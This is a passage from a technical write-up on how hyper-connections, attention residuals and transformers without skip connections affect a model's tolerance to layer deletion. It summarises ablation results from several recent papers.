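Hyper-connections are the designs with several parallel residual streams, such as the one in DeepSeek-V4. If X_l holds the streams as rows, a block F updates them by

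    X_(l+1) = R X_l + wᵀ F(r X_l)

Here r contains the weights the block uses to read the streams, w contains the weights it uses to write to them, and R mixes the streams with one another. Deleting the block can mean removing only F and keeping the mixing, or skipping the whole step, including R. These are equivalent only if R is the identity matrix.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* shows that this choice could matter in early layers. With every block in DeepSeek-V4-Flash still running, replacing R with the identity in layers 0 to 21 raised perplexity by 41%, while doing so in layers 22 to 42 raised it by only 1.9%. Fixing each early R at its average value raised perplexity by just 0.2%, so the model depends on this mixing but hardly on adapting it to each token.

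Some newer designs leave out the mixing. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that R stayed close to the identity in a 0.75-billion-parameter model, even though training could have changed it. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) used learned reading and writing weights without mixing and matched the quality of DeepSeek's design. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large models have adopted a version with R fixed at the identity. In such a model, each stream is again a plain sum of contributions, and a deletion removes one term. The model should therefore tolerate deletion about as well as a standard transformer.

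Attention residuals change the sum more deeply, because each block applies its own weights to earlier outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that adds up outputs within groups of four layers, then weights each group's sum separately in later blocks. These weights are visible, but they may not reliably show which layers depend on which.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested this in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The task was to find the value that belonged to a given key in a short list, with four options. Javadov stopped blocks from reading one kind of source and scaled up the weights on the others to compensate:

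| Source removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Embedding | 23.5% |
| Group in progress | 32.5% |
| Most recent completed group | 54.5% |
| Older completed groups | 47.0% |

The most recent completed group received about 9% of the weight, but removing it had no detectable effect on accuracy. The older groups mattered almost entirely to attention blocks in the last third of the network, so this dependency also spans many layers. The embedding mattered almost entirely to early MLP blocks. The experiment tested one small model on one artificial task, and it cut routes between layers without deleting any layer.

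Nobody seems to have published a test yet that deletes whole layers from a model with hyper-connections or attention residuals. In the closest experiment, Peng and colleagues removed and restored whole streams.

### Transformers without skip connections

A transformer without skip connections would allow the most direct comparison with the VGG experiment, but such models are difficult to train. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) found that a standard transformer could not learn properly without its skip connections, and its loss stayed at around 7.5. Modifying the attention made training possible, but *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) reports that such training takes about five times as many steps to reach the same performance.

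Newer methods have made this more practical. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) redesigns attention to remain stable without skip connections, motivated partly by the concern that skip connections discourage models from using their full depth. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) combines special starting weights, a different optimiser and scaled attention. Its models avoid the extreme activations of comparable models with skip connections, but are somewhat less accurate.

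It is unclear whether anyone has deleted layers from a transformer without skip connections. If skip connections are the reason ordinary transformers tolerate deletion, removing almost any layer from a skipless one should do severe damage, as in VGG. If a skipless transformer also tolerated deletion, there would have to be another explanation, perhaps that neighbouring layers learn to represent information in similar ways.
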